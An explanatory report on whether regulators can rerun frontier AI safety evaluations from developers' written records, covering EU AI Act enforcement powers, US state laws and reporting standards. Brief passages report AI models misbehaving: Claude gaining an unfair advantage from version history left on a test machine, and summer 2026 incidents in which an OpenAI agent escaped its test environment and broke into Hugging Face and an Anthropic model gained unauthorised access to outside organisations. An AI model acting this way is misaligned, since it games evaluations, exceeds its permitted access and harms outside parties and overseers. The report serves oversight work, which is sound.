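# Reproducing a frontier developer's AI evaluation from its written record

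## What it means to rerun an evaluation from its written record

Companies that develop the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. These tests are called evaluations. In an evaluation, a tester gives a model a set of tasks under stated conditions and scores the results to measure what the model can do or tends to do. The score may show that the model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards.

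Outsiders mostly learn about these tests from prose. The developer publishes a model report, also called a system card or model card, describing the model and its safety tests, and may give a regulator further confidential documents. The written record is everything the developer has written about an evaluation, including these documents but not code, logs or weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The question is whether a regulator could use that record to run the test again and get a comparable score. The regulator would have little settled practice to follow. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that ran until March 2026, that consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

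### One task from start to finish

Many current evaluations test agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, uses an invented coding task to show all the parts of such an evaluation. In the task, a login system can let in someone who leaves the password field empty, and the agent has to find the flaw in the code and fix it.

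The test starts from a snapshot, which is one fixed version of the model's weights together with the configuration in which the developer tested it. A product name is not enough to identify a snapshot. As Samwald, Bengio and colleagues point out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), one model may exist in many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safety mitigations. One may be a helpful-only version, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals and uses to measure capability.

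The agent receives a prompt, the text that describes the task, often preceded by standing instructions. Small omissions in this text can change the result. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work. If a task requires a script but doesn't specify where to save it, and the grading program checks only one location, a competent agent may fail.

The model then produces its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the sampling settings control the choice among them. At a temperature near zero, the model nearly always picks the most probable token, while at a higher temperature it picks less likely ones more often. Another setting, top-p, limits the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p, and a third caps the response's length. Two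 attempts at the login task will therefore usually take different paths. Outputs still vary at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the EU.

On its own, a model only produces text. The scaffold is the software around it that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. When the model outputs a request to open a file, for example, the scaffold opens the file and adds the contents to what the model reads next. This loop continues until the agent stops or uses up its token budget, which limits how much text it can read and write on one task. An agent's score therefore always measures the model and scaffold together.

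All of this happens on a test machine, usually an isolated environment with the faulty login system installed. The machine's state is also part of the test. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the version history left by earlier attempts.

When the agent has finished changing the program, a grader decides whether the result is correct. A grader can be a person, a program or a second model, and the login task has several. One program checks that the system now rejects both an empty password and a missing one. Another checks the security log for a record of the blocked login, and others scan the code for faults and confirm that the agent used the expected tools. A second model judges the quality of the code against written criteria. Anthropic notes that a real coding evaluation would typically use fewer graders.

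The score combines these verdicts over all tasks and attempts, and the same agent can get very different scores depending on the rule for combining them. If an agent has a 75% chance of solving each task, independently at each attempt, its average success rate is 75%. Under pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, its expected score with three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. If the rule requires success on all three attempts, the expected score is 0.75³, or about 42%.

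### What the regulator has and what it lacks

A regulator with only the written record can read about the login task but cannot have any model attempt it. This section therefore considers a regulator that also has some way to run the model, through the public service or by arrangement with the developer.

Such a regulator still lacks the developer's code, which contains the scaffold, the graders and the exact prompts, and the logs, which show what the agent did on each attempt. It also cannot ask the staff, who may remember choices that nobody wrote down. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) describes an ordinary study as involving hundreds or thousands of choices, many of them barely conscious, such as whether to shake or stir a flask and for how long. The investigator may not realize which of these choices affect the result. In an evaluation,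 the equivalents include how long a command may run before the scaffold cuts it off and how the grader treats a correct answer in the wrong format.

In *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, Gundersen (2020) describes how a team trying to reproduce the results of the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero found that the first paper omitted several necessary details. Gundersen concludes that written language is "a poor replacement for code".

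That verdict may be too pessimistic for simple tests. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, compared four software libraries that implement GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The libraries use different prompts and default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1, yet independent runs have matched the scores that developers report. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature on one open model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, chance could explain that spread. But GPQA-Diamond has no scaffold or test machine, and its grader only has to read off a letter. The login task has a scaffold, a test machine and a grader that must do more, and the regulator would have to build each of them from a description.

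### Four ways of repeating a test

Someone who says that they have "reproduced" an evaluation may have done one of four quite different things.

Rerunning an evaluation may mean recalculating the score from stored outputs. For the login task, this would involve regrading the developer's saved transcripts and finished programs without running the model again. Regrading can expose a mistake in grading or arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether the model would perform the same way a second time.

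Someone who says they reran an evaluation may have run the developer's own code on the model again. In that case, the agent makes new attempts with the original scaffold and graders.

Researchers who say they reproduced an evaluation may have rebuilt the test from the developer's description, with a new scaffold, machine and graders. Or they may have built a different test of the same ability, for example by giving the agent different software with a different security flaw.

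A rerun is the same evaluation carried out again by someone other than the developer. They can run the developer's code or rebuild the test from its description. Recalculating the results is not a rerun, because nobody runs the model, and neither is running a different test. A regulator with only the written record and access to the model can rebuild the test or design a new one, but it cannot run the developer's code or recalculate the results.

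Scientists use the words repeatability, reproducibility and replicability for such distinctions, but they disagree most about the last two. Repeatability usually means that the same people repeat the same measurement under the same conditions. The National Academies define reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same input data, code and conditions, and replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that each collect their own data. Other authors reverse these meanings, and some use the two words interchangeably. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) swapped its own two definitions in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) to agree with other sciences. It now calls a result "reproduced" when another team obtains it with the original authors' materials, and "replicated" when the team develops its materials independently.

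Gundersen avoids the dispute by using one word, reproducibility, and classifying it by what the original team shared: a text description only (R1), text and code (R2), text and data (R3), or all of these (R4). The regulator's case is R1, which *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) ranks as the minimal kind. The table matches the four acts to the three vocabularies. Some matches are rough because none of the vocabularies was designed with AI evaluations by regulators in mind.

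| Act | What it requires | National Academies | ACM, since 2020 | Gundersen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the score | Stored outputs, scoring rules | Reproducibility | Reproduced | R3 or R4 |
| Run the developer's code | Code, tasks, model access | Reproducibility, arguably replicability | Reproduced | R4 |
| Rebuild from the description | Written record, model access | Replicability | Replicated | R1 |
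| Build a different test | A definition of the ability, model access | Replicability or generalizability | No clear term | Corroboration |

A rerun that uses the developer's code is hard to classify. The tasks and code are the same as before, which suggests reproducibility. But the model generates new outputs, and if those outputs are the data, the second run is a new study. Gundersen uses "corroboration" to mean supporting a hypothesis with a new and different experiment rather than repeating an old one.

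The choice of definition matters in practice in Europe. The Code of Practice by Samwald and colleagues is a voluntary tool that helps developers show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's page on the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. The Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible, and the glossary explains that others should be able to get consistent results "using the same input data, computational techniques, code, and model evaluation conditions". This is nearly the National Academies' wording, and it describes a second team that has the developer's materials, which a written record does not supply. Among the ways to demonstrate reproducibility, Samwald and colleagues mention a secure release to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, of evaluation data, code, details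 of the computing environment and elicitation techniques, as well as documentation of the methods. A regulator that has only the documentation and rebuilds the test from it is attempting something harder than what the Code calls reproducibility.

Rebuilding an evaluation has one advantage over running the original code. If an independent team writes its own code and reaches the same conclusion, the conclusion evidently does not depend on a quirk of the original program. Gundersen argues that other investigators who run the same program on the same hardware are merely pushing the button, which has little if any value. This is a reasonable judgement about science, but a regulator may well want to run the original code, because it cannot simply trust that the developer's code produced the reported score.

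The drawback of rebuilding an evaluation is that a difference in scores has several possible causes. The developer or the regulator may have made a mistake, or the record may have left out a choice that mattered. The National Academies warn that even a rigorous and openly reported study may fail to replicate, so a mismatch does not prove misconduct.

Whether a rerun succeeds also depends on what has to match the original. Gundersen distinguishes between getting the same raw outcomes, different outcomes that support the same analysis, and a different analysis that leads to the same conclusion. An agent will rarely write the same repair to the login system twice, so a rerun can't be expected to produce identical outcomes. But a regulator could find a somewhat different score and still conclude, as the developer did, that the model is below a capability threshold. How close two scores must be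 to count as a match is a separate statistical question.

### Why a regulator would rerun a test at all

The most obvious reason to rerun an evaluation is that the original result may be wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce the results of published research. One of its researchers then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance and were impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after the bugs were fixed and the model was run with a less restrictive scaffold. Because these changes were made together, it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the grading. But an error of this size could put a model on the wrong side of a capability threshold.

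Whether a rebuilt test would have caught the error depends on where the error was. If the record said that answers within rounding distance were acceptable and the code did otherwise, a regulator programming its own grader from the record would get a higher score and look into the difference. If the record itself prescribed an exact match, the regulator would copy the error. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found a fault in its own tasks that illustrates the difficulty. Several tasks told the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader required it to exceed that score, so models that followed the instruction were at a disadvantage to models that ignored it.

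Selective reporting is a second concern. The National Academies note that incentives in science favour positive results. A developer's incentives are more mixed, since a high coding score helps to sell a product and a high score on a weapons test may bring costly safeguards. Suppose a developer runs one setup ten times and reports only the lowest result. Fresh runs of that setup would tend to score higher, and the regulator might notice. If the developer instead tried ten scaffolds and reported only the least successful, a faithful rerun of that scaffold would confirm the low score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded. Without such records, outsiders would find this kind of selection hard to detect.

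A regulator may also suspect that the developer overlooked a capability. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, using prompts, tools and scaffolds, and sometimes extra computing power or further training. Too little elicitation, or the wrong kind, leads to under-elicitation, a score below what the model could reach. Samwald and colleagues ask developers to at least match the elicitation that relevant misusers could manage, so a regulator has good reason to check whether developers did.

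An exact rerun is of little use for finding a capability the developer missed, because it omits whatever the developer failed to try. The regulator has to depart from the record, perhaps with a better scaffold or a larger token budget. But a higher score from a changed test does not show that the developer misreported the original one. A regulator that suspects both a missed capability and a misreported score needs two sets of runs, one that follows the record as closely as possible and one with changes meant to raise the score.

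## What developers must record and what regulators can demand

The law determines how much developers must record about their tests and whether a regulator that wants to rerun an evaluation can insist on running the model. The EU has detailed rules on both, and its AI Office has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. The US has no federal equivalent, though New York and California have passed their own laws.

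### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

The AI Act places extra obligations on developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks that come with the most advanced models, for instance to public health or security. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, and the Code of Practice sets out in detail how they can do so. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so according to the European Commission it must do this for transparency and copyright. Samwald and colleagues state that even following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

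For signatories, Measure 7.3 is the most important provision for a rerun. It requires them to give the AI Office a model report containing all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. For each evaluation, the report must describe the tasks, how the developer ran and scored them, and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must also compare the scores with human baselines where these exist, and across model versions and evaluation settings. These comparisons give a regulator several results to check a rebuilt test against. If a developer reports 30% with one scaffold and 45% with another, the rebuilt test should show a similar gap.

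The Code requires only that the level of detail in the descriptions be proportionate to the risk. For the login task, a developer could report that one program tests the repaired system and that a second model judges the code. That would describe the scoring, but a regulator could not write the same grader from it. The model report must also list the versions that the developer has released or will release, and include the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's first message. The developer may have used a different version or system prompt in the test.

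Samples of the model's work partly make up for thin descriptions. A signatory must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which for an agent may be records of whole attempts. It must also include any attempts that materially affect the understanding of a risk, and supply a "sufficiently large number" of further random samples if the AI Office asks. One such record may help someone rebuild a test more than a page of description, because it can show the actual wording of a prompt and the format in which the model calls a tool.

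Five samples are too few to find faults reliably. If a grading error affects one attempt in ten, the chance that five random samples include at least one affected attempt is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With thirty samples the chance is about 96%, so a regulator that plans a rerun has good reason to ask for more than the minimum.

The AI Office should have the model report by the time the developer releases the model in the EU, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may take up to 15 more business days, provided it sends an interim report. The interim report must justify the decision to release the model but need not contain the evaluation details of Measure 7.3. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office learns exactly how the developer tested it.

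The public gets less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summarised version of the model report if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from it. The summary need only contain high-level descriptions of the results. An academic may therefore be unable to reproduce an evaluation from the published summary, even if the AI Office could do so from the confidential report.

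Measure 10.1 requires the developer to draw up a detailed description of its evaluations, including their results and strategies, and provide it to the AI Office on request. The developer must keep this documentation for at least ten years after the model's release. It must also keep track of key decisions in its risk assessment and its reasons for choosing particular methods. These notes may remain scattered across the company until the Office asks for them, and the Code sets no separate retention period for them. They could help with a rerun, since they may explain why the developer dropped a task or chose a particular scaffold.

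The ten-year rule applies to documentation. Measure 10.1 does not mention test code, logs or the state of the test machines. Whether a developer must also keep the weights for ten years is a separate question.

### Duties and examples

Appendix 3.1 of the Code requires evaluations to be reproducible, as part of a commitment to high scientific and technical rigour. The glossary lists three ways to show reproducibility: securely releasing data and code to the AI Office, having independent parties review or reproduce the evaluation, or using publicly available interfaces, standards and tools.

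Samwald and colleagues present these as examples, introducing them with "e.g." and joining them with "and/or". The same glossary defines "including" as introducing a required minimum. The contents of the model report, such as its descriptions and random samples, follow "including" and are therefore required, while the release of test code follows "e.g." and is only an example.

A signatory must make its evaluations reproducible, but it does not have to hand over the materials that would make a rerun easy. It could cite a successful peer review instead. If the reviewers only read a description and judge the method sound, the developer could claim reproducibility for a test that nobody outside the company has run. It is unclear whether the AI Office, which assesses compliance, would accept this. The Office could reasonably find that one favourable review is weak evidence that others can obtain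 the same result.

During development, signatories run lighter evaluations at chosen points, for example after a certain amount of training, and these need not follow Appendix 3. A signatory also need not repeat parts of a model's earlier risk assessment that are still appropriate, so a model report may rely partly on tests of an earlier version. Small and medium-sized companies may include less detail in their reports. A regulator should check which kind of test produced a score before treating a failed rerun as a breach of the Code.

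### From a request for information to access to the model

The AI Act's enforcement powers apply whether or not a developer has signed the Code. Article 91 covers requests for information. Developers are legally obliged to answer formal requests, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026. If a developer ignores one, the Commission can issue a new request, then fine the developer if it still doesn't respond. Fines for breaking the Act can reach 3% of annual turnover.

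The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires it to first consult the AI Board, in which the member states take part. To check whether a developer is complying with the Act, the Office may evaluate the model only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. A regulator that doubted a reported score would therefore ask for details first, and could rerun the evaluation if the answers did not resolve the doubt.

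Article 92 does not define "insufficient". One sensible reading is that information is insufficient when two competent teams could build materially different tests from it. Another is that a full and consistent answer is sufficient even if nobody has confirmed the score. The second reading would make it hard to rerun an evaluation just to check whether the developer told the truth.

When the Office investigates systemic risks at EU level, it can evaluate a model without first finding the developer's information insufficient. One likely trigger, mentioned in Article 92, is an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a guide from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, an alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel and must state its reasons and the relevant facts.

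Before requesting access to a model, the Office may also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal testing and safeguards. This could be as useful for a rerun as another document, because the Office could use it to question the engineers who ran the original test.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details of access. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A Commission decision demanding access must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the time limit. Article 2 names several forms of access, which would help with a rerun in different ways.

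| Form of access | What it could add to a rerun |
|---|---|
| Application programming interface (API), through which other programs send requests to the model | New attempts at the tasks, using the settings that the interface offers |
| Internal access | Versions or settings that customers cannot use |
| Source code | Details of how the developer's software prepares and handles requests |
| Weights | Runs on machines that the regulator controls |
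| Hosting infrastructure | Runs on the developer's own serving software and hardware |
| Inspecting and modifying the system state during an interaction | A view of what happens in the middle of an attempt |

The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, and the regulation does not limit it to that access. But the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so a regulator repeating a multiple-choice test might struggle to justify demanding the weights if an API would do. The developer must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. The decision can also set minimum requirements for speed and throughput. These matter for agent evaluations, in which a single attempt takes a long series of model calls and could run out of time on a slow connection.

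The regulation is less clear about access to the original test. Its list covers the model and the infrastructure that hosts it, but does not name the developer's tasks, scaffold, graders or logs of earlier runs. The Commission could argue that "source code" includes the test code, or that employee-level access extends to internal evaluation tools. It could also try to obtain these materials as information under Article 91. A developer might reply that Article 92 provides access to a model and that a grader is not part of it. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, a regulator can be more confident of getting the model than the code that produced the score.

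Article 2 also lets the Commission require the developer to disable logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This protects tests the developer has not seen, because a developer that could read the prompts might train a later model on them, or recognise a rerun in progress and treat it differently from ordinary use. The regulator would then have to keep its own complete logs, since no one else would have a record of the runs.

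The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This could be awkward in a small field, where organisations with experience of testing frontier models may have gained it by working with the developers. The regulation contains no rule that a past contract automatically disqualifies an expert.

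The Commission can use its powers of evaluation, including to rerun a test, before it opens a case that might lead to a fine. If it later sends the developer preliminary findings, the developer has at least 21 days to respond in writing and can see redacted copies of the documents they cite. Outside lawyers and technical experts working for the developer can normally see unredacted documents on the file under strict terms, though not the Commission's internal documents. A regulator that relies on a rerun should therefore expect the developer's experts to ask about its prompts, scaffold and excluded attempts, and will need to document its own test better than the developer may have documented the original.

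### How the EU has used these powers

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The rules become enforceable in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

The unit can draw on outside help. The Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and names Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, whose role includes model testing and evaluation. But by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

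The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026) that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional obligations. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside and how they monitor models after release. These questions bear on whether outsiders can test a model at all, but Virkkunen did not describe any request for the details of a particular evaluation.

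OpenAI and Anthropic attracted closer attention because of incidents during the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to Euronews reporting cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. If it also found the answers to those requests insufficient, Article 92 would allow it to evaluate the models for compliance.

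The incidents have also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Constantin reports that lawyers believe the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the AI Office might be unable to demand access to a version that a developer tested but never released. The argument looks weaker for a model already on the market, even if it was evaluated before release.

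By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In an open letter described in the same newsletter, three policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to follow these requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They argued that the Act's most demanding obligations rely on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results.

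None of these accounts mentions an evaluation under Article 92. The Commission may have started one without announcing it, but there is no public example yet of the AI Office rerunning a developer's test.

### New York and California

In the US, New York came closest to requiring a record that outsiders could use. The version of the RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record the specific tests they used to assess a frontier model, and the results, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. Developers would have had to keep this information while the model was deployed and for five years afterwards.

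The New York clause was stricter than Measure 10.1 of the EU's Code because it required a record that let others replicate the procedure. A long account of the login task that omitted the token budget might pass as a "detailed description" in Europe, but it would fall short in New York if others could not repeat the procedure without that number. But developers had to make the record only "as and when reasonably possible", and a record could comply even if a second team followed it and got a different score, because only the procedure had to be replicable.

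Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The March 2026 amendment brought it close to California's SB 53 and apparently removed the replication requirement.

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, is mainly about publication. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that redacts these documents must keep the unredacted information for five years, but the law does not require even the unredacted versions to contain enough detail for anyone to repeat a test. It also does not give the state a power like the one in Article 92, so a Californian official who doubted a published result would have no express right under SB 53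 to run the model.

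## What evaluation records contain and leave out

How much of a test a regulator can rebuild depends on how much the developer wrote down. One baseline is a comparison of three model reports from spring 2025, which covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers have published a good deal in this area.

### Three model reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) covers the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time. Some other companies had published no report for their flagship models, or too little about these evaluations for a useful comparison, so the results probably make reporting across the industry look better than it was.

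The comparison used STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of this kind. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues set it out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria range from the threat that a test addresses to how the developer interprets the score. Each criterion has minimum requirements for partial credit and further requirements for full credit. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so the comparison counts 23 criteria.

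For most of the evaluations, two of the three authors independently judged every criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment. Because time was short, only one analyst made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. All three authors had also helped to write STREAM, so people new to the standard might apply it differently.

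Reed and colleagues scored each of the 23 criteria by the best performance in any of the three reports. By this measure, developers met 16 criteria at least partly, including eight fully, and no report met the other seven even partly. Each individual evaluation did much worse. In the o3 report, a test on laboratory protocols at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, but a set of long-form questions on biological risk met only 8 of 22. The best evaluation in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

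The description of elicitation was among the seven criteria that no report met. A report gets partial credit only if it includes every element of the minimum, so it could describe its prompts and tools and still get no credit.

None of the reports gave an example question either. The Opus 4 report, for instance, includes results from a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps for turning an agent into a weapon. A regulator could commission 33 questions on the same subject, but it couldn't tell from the description whether the originals test knowledge of simple facts or planning and reasoning, so the new score would come from a different test.

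The comparison understates what a regulator could find out about evaluations that use public benchmarks, because STREAM gives credit only for information in the model report itself. If a developer left out the number of questions in a public benchmark, a regulator could find it in the benchmark's own paper, whereas a private test usually has no published source to check.

A much larger survey from June 2026 found little of the information that a rerun needs, although Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed. The survey, *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), checked about 100,000 published results from 30 organisations for a few basic settings and found at least one missing in 96.5% of cases. The maximum response length was missing in 95.6% and the temperature in 93.9%. For tests of agents, the published results never included the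 evaluation plan or the limits on the run.

When a developer and a third party had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, the third parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers 0.0%. These figures come from a database that draws on leaderboards, converted test files and community contributions, so a temperature that a developer mentioned only deep in a model report might count as missing. The true gap may therefore be smaller.

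### What STREAM requires on elicitation

STREAM has three elicitation criteria, covering the model version, its safeguards and the methods testers used to bring out its abilities. The table breaks them down further.

| Item | Minimum | Additional requirement for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, whether any is identical to the released one, and whether each had full or reduced safeguards | If the developer tested only other versions, an estimate of how their capability differs from the released one |
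| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active, and whether testers tried to get around them | How hard the testers tried, or why they did not try; how far refusals affected the test |
| Prompts | A brief description | How testers designed the prompts, with examples if possible |
| Sampling | The strategy, such as keeping the best of several answers | Settings such as temperature |
| Tools and scaffold | Whether the model had any; for agents, the scaffold or how testers developed it, with an outline of the tools and environment | A high degree of detail |
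| Fine-tuning | A description, if testers did any | The dataset |
| Resource limits | None | The maximum time or number of tokens |

Even a report that earned full credit on every criterion would leave a regulator guessing about how to repeat the evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues provide sample text for each criterion, written about an invented model, to show exemplary reporting. In the sample on elicitation, the testers generate five answers to each question and keep the highest-scoring one. When a question gets low scores, they generate up to three more answers with varied wordings of the prompt. A regulator would have to decide what counts as a low score and how to vary the wording. Later the testers tell the model to play a senior research scientist and break complex protocols into sequential questions. Two competent teams could follow that description and write quite different prompts.

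This is hardly a defect in STREAM, which is meant to let readers judge whether a developer tested a model well. An expert can conclude from the sample text that the testers made a serious effort, even without being able to repeat their tests. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a highly detailed report may not let others replicate every result, because the model version, scaffold or test may be private.

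Under STREAM, a developer that uses an open-source scaffold need only name it. If the developer also gives the version number and lists any changes, a regulator can download the same program, which makes a one-line description more useful than several pages about a private scaffold.

### Whether a completed form would be enough

Evaluation Cards, a format proposed by Reuel and colleagues, combines information about a model, a benchmark and the test run. For an ordinary question-and-answer test, its reproducibility check requires only the temperature and the maximum response length. For an agent, it also requires the harness (the software that runs the test), the evaluation plan and the limits. Reuel and colleagues describe this as a minimal set, which excludes the hardware and the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices).

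A developer could therefore pass the check for the login task without describing the faulty program or its graders. A separate 28-field measure of completeness covers matters such as the benchmark's goals, scoring and known limitations, and would mainly help a reader interpret a score. The format can also draw on a shared repository that accepts results for individual questions. If a developer put its results there, a regulator could see which tasks the model had solved and compare them one by one. That would help, although the developer would then be supplying data as well as a written record.

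Audit Cards, another proposal from 2025, cover the circumstances of an evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues mention limits on computing power and access to datasets, and independent checks such as audit trails and peer review. A completed Audit Card could give a regulator good reason to trust or doubt a score, but it would be of little use for rebuilding the test, because a programmer can't write a grader just from knowing that someone reviewed it.

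The VERSIO-AI checklist comes from *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), a study that identified 18,574 academic papers evaluating language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Only 18.4% of the papers read in full gave the date of the evaluation. Among the full papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, 21.2% disclosed whether this feature was on. The 13-item checklist is meant to make authors report the configuration they tested. The study discusses settings such as the reasoning mode, tools, scaffold, temperature and prompt design.

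Of the four, VERSIO-AI seems best suited to a simple rerun, in which a tester puts published questions to a model anyone can use. The agreement between different versions of GPQA-Diamond suggests that a completed checklist, the questions and the exact prompt might well be enough for this. The checklist was not designed for a private agent test. Gringras and Salahshoor also point out that it can assess only what authors report, so a completed form can't show whether something unreported affected the result.

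None of the forms would be enough to reproduce the login task, even if the developer filled them in conscientiously, because they record descriptions of programs and the regulator needs programs that behave like the originals.

### Which details words can capture

The table below lists the parts of an evaluation. The middle column is a rough judgement, based where relevant on the comparison by Reed and colleagues and the survey by Reuel and colleagues. Practice varies between developers, and the last column assumes a developer willing to write everything down.

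| Ingredient | Do reports usually state it? | Can words state it exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | By name, not always by exact version | They can identify it, but the regulator still needs access to it |
| Tasks | Subject and format; rarely the tasks themselves | Yes for written questions, if the record contains all of them; no for a faulty program or a simulated network |
| Prompts | In general terms | Yes, if the record contains the full text |
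| Sampling settings | Rarely | Yes, in a few numbers |
| Serving software | Rarely | Partly; version numbers help only if the regulator can get the same software |
| Scaffold | In outline | Only by naming public code and its version |
| Token budget | Rarely | Yes, in one number, if the record explains what counts towards it |
| Test machine | In outline | Partly; a list of installed software may miss files and settings that matter |
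| Grader | Type and general criteria | Yes for an answer key; seldom for a program or a human expert |
| Attempts and scoring rule | Sometimes | Yes |
| Excluded tasks | Rarely | Yes, if someone kept a list with reasons |
| Elicitation effort | Methods, sometimes in outline | Hours and methods, yes; skill, no |

Some of the details that developers most often leave out, such as the temperature, token budget and number of attempts, would fit on one line, yet they can change a score considerably, as later sections show. A written description of a private scaffold, however, could run to fifty pages and still omit the behaviour that determines whether an agent recovers from an error. A regulator with limited time should therefore insist on complete numbers and full prompts in the record, and ask for the scaffold and graders as files.

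### Why details are missing

Developers withhold some details deliberately. A full question about enhancing a virus could help someone trying to enhance one, and so could an account of how testers got around a model's safeguards. Elicitation methods may be commercially valuable. Developers also worry that published questions will end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example with the most sensitive parts removed, since one question reveals little. This is a sensible way to inform readers, but rebuilding the test requires every question.

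STREAM addresses this problem through attestation. The developer gives the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which states in the model report what it has confirmed. The developer can receive credit for information that the public never sees. An attestation that the elicitation was rigorous may reassure readers, but it doesn't include the prompts. A regulator planning a rerun would have to be the independent body or obtain the material from it.

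Other details are missing because nobody thought they mattered. For example, the three reports from 2025 all included a version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its results but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Secrecy probably doesn't explain either omission, since a competitor had published the equivalent information. Reed and colleagues note that developers could fix many such gaps by copying a few facts from the benchmark's original paper.

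Sometimes a developer could not have known that a detail would matter. OpenAI reported which format of the virology test it gave o3, but it could not have warned readers that the test's makers recommend a harder format, because they published that recommendation later.

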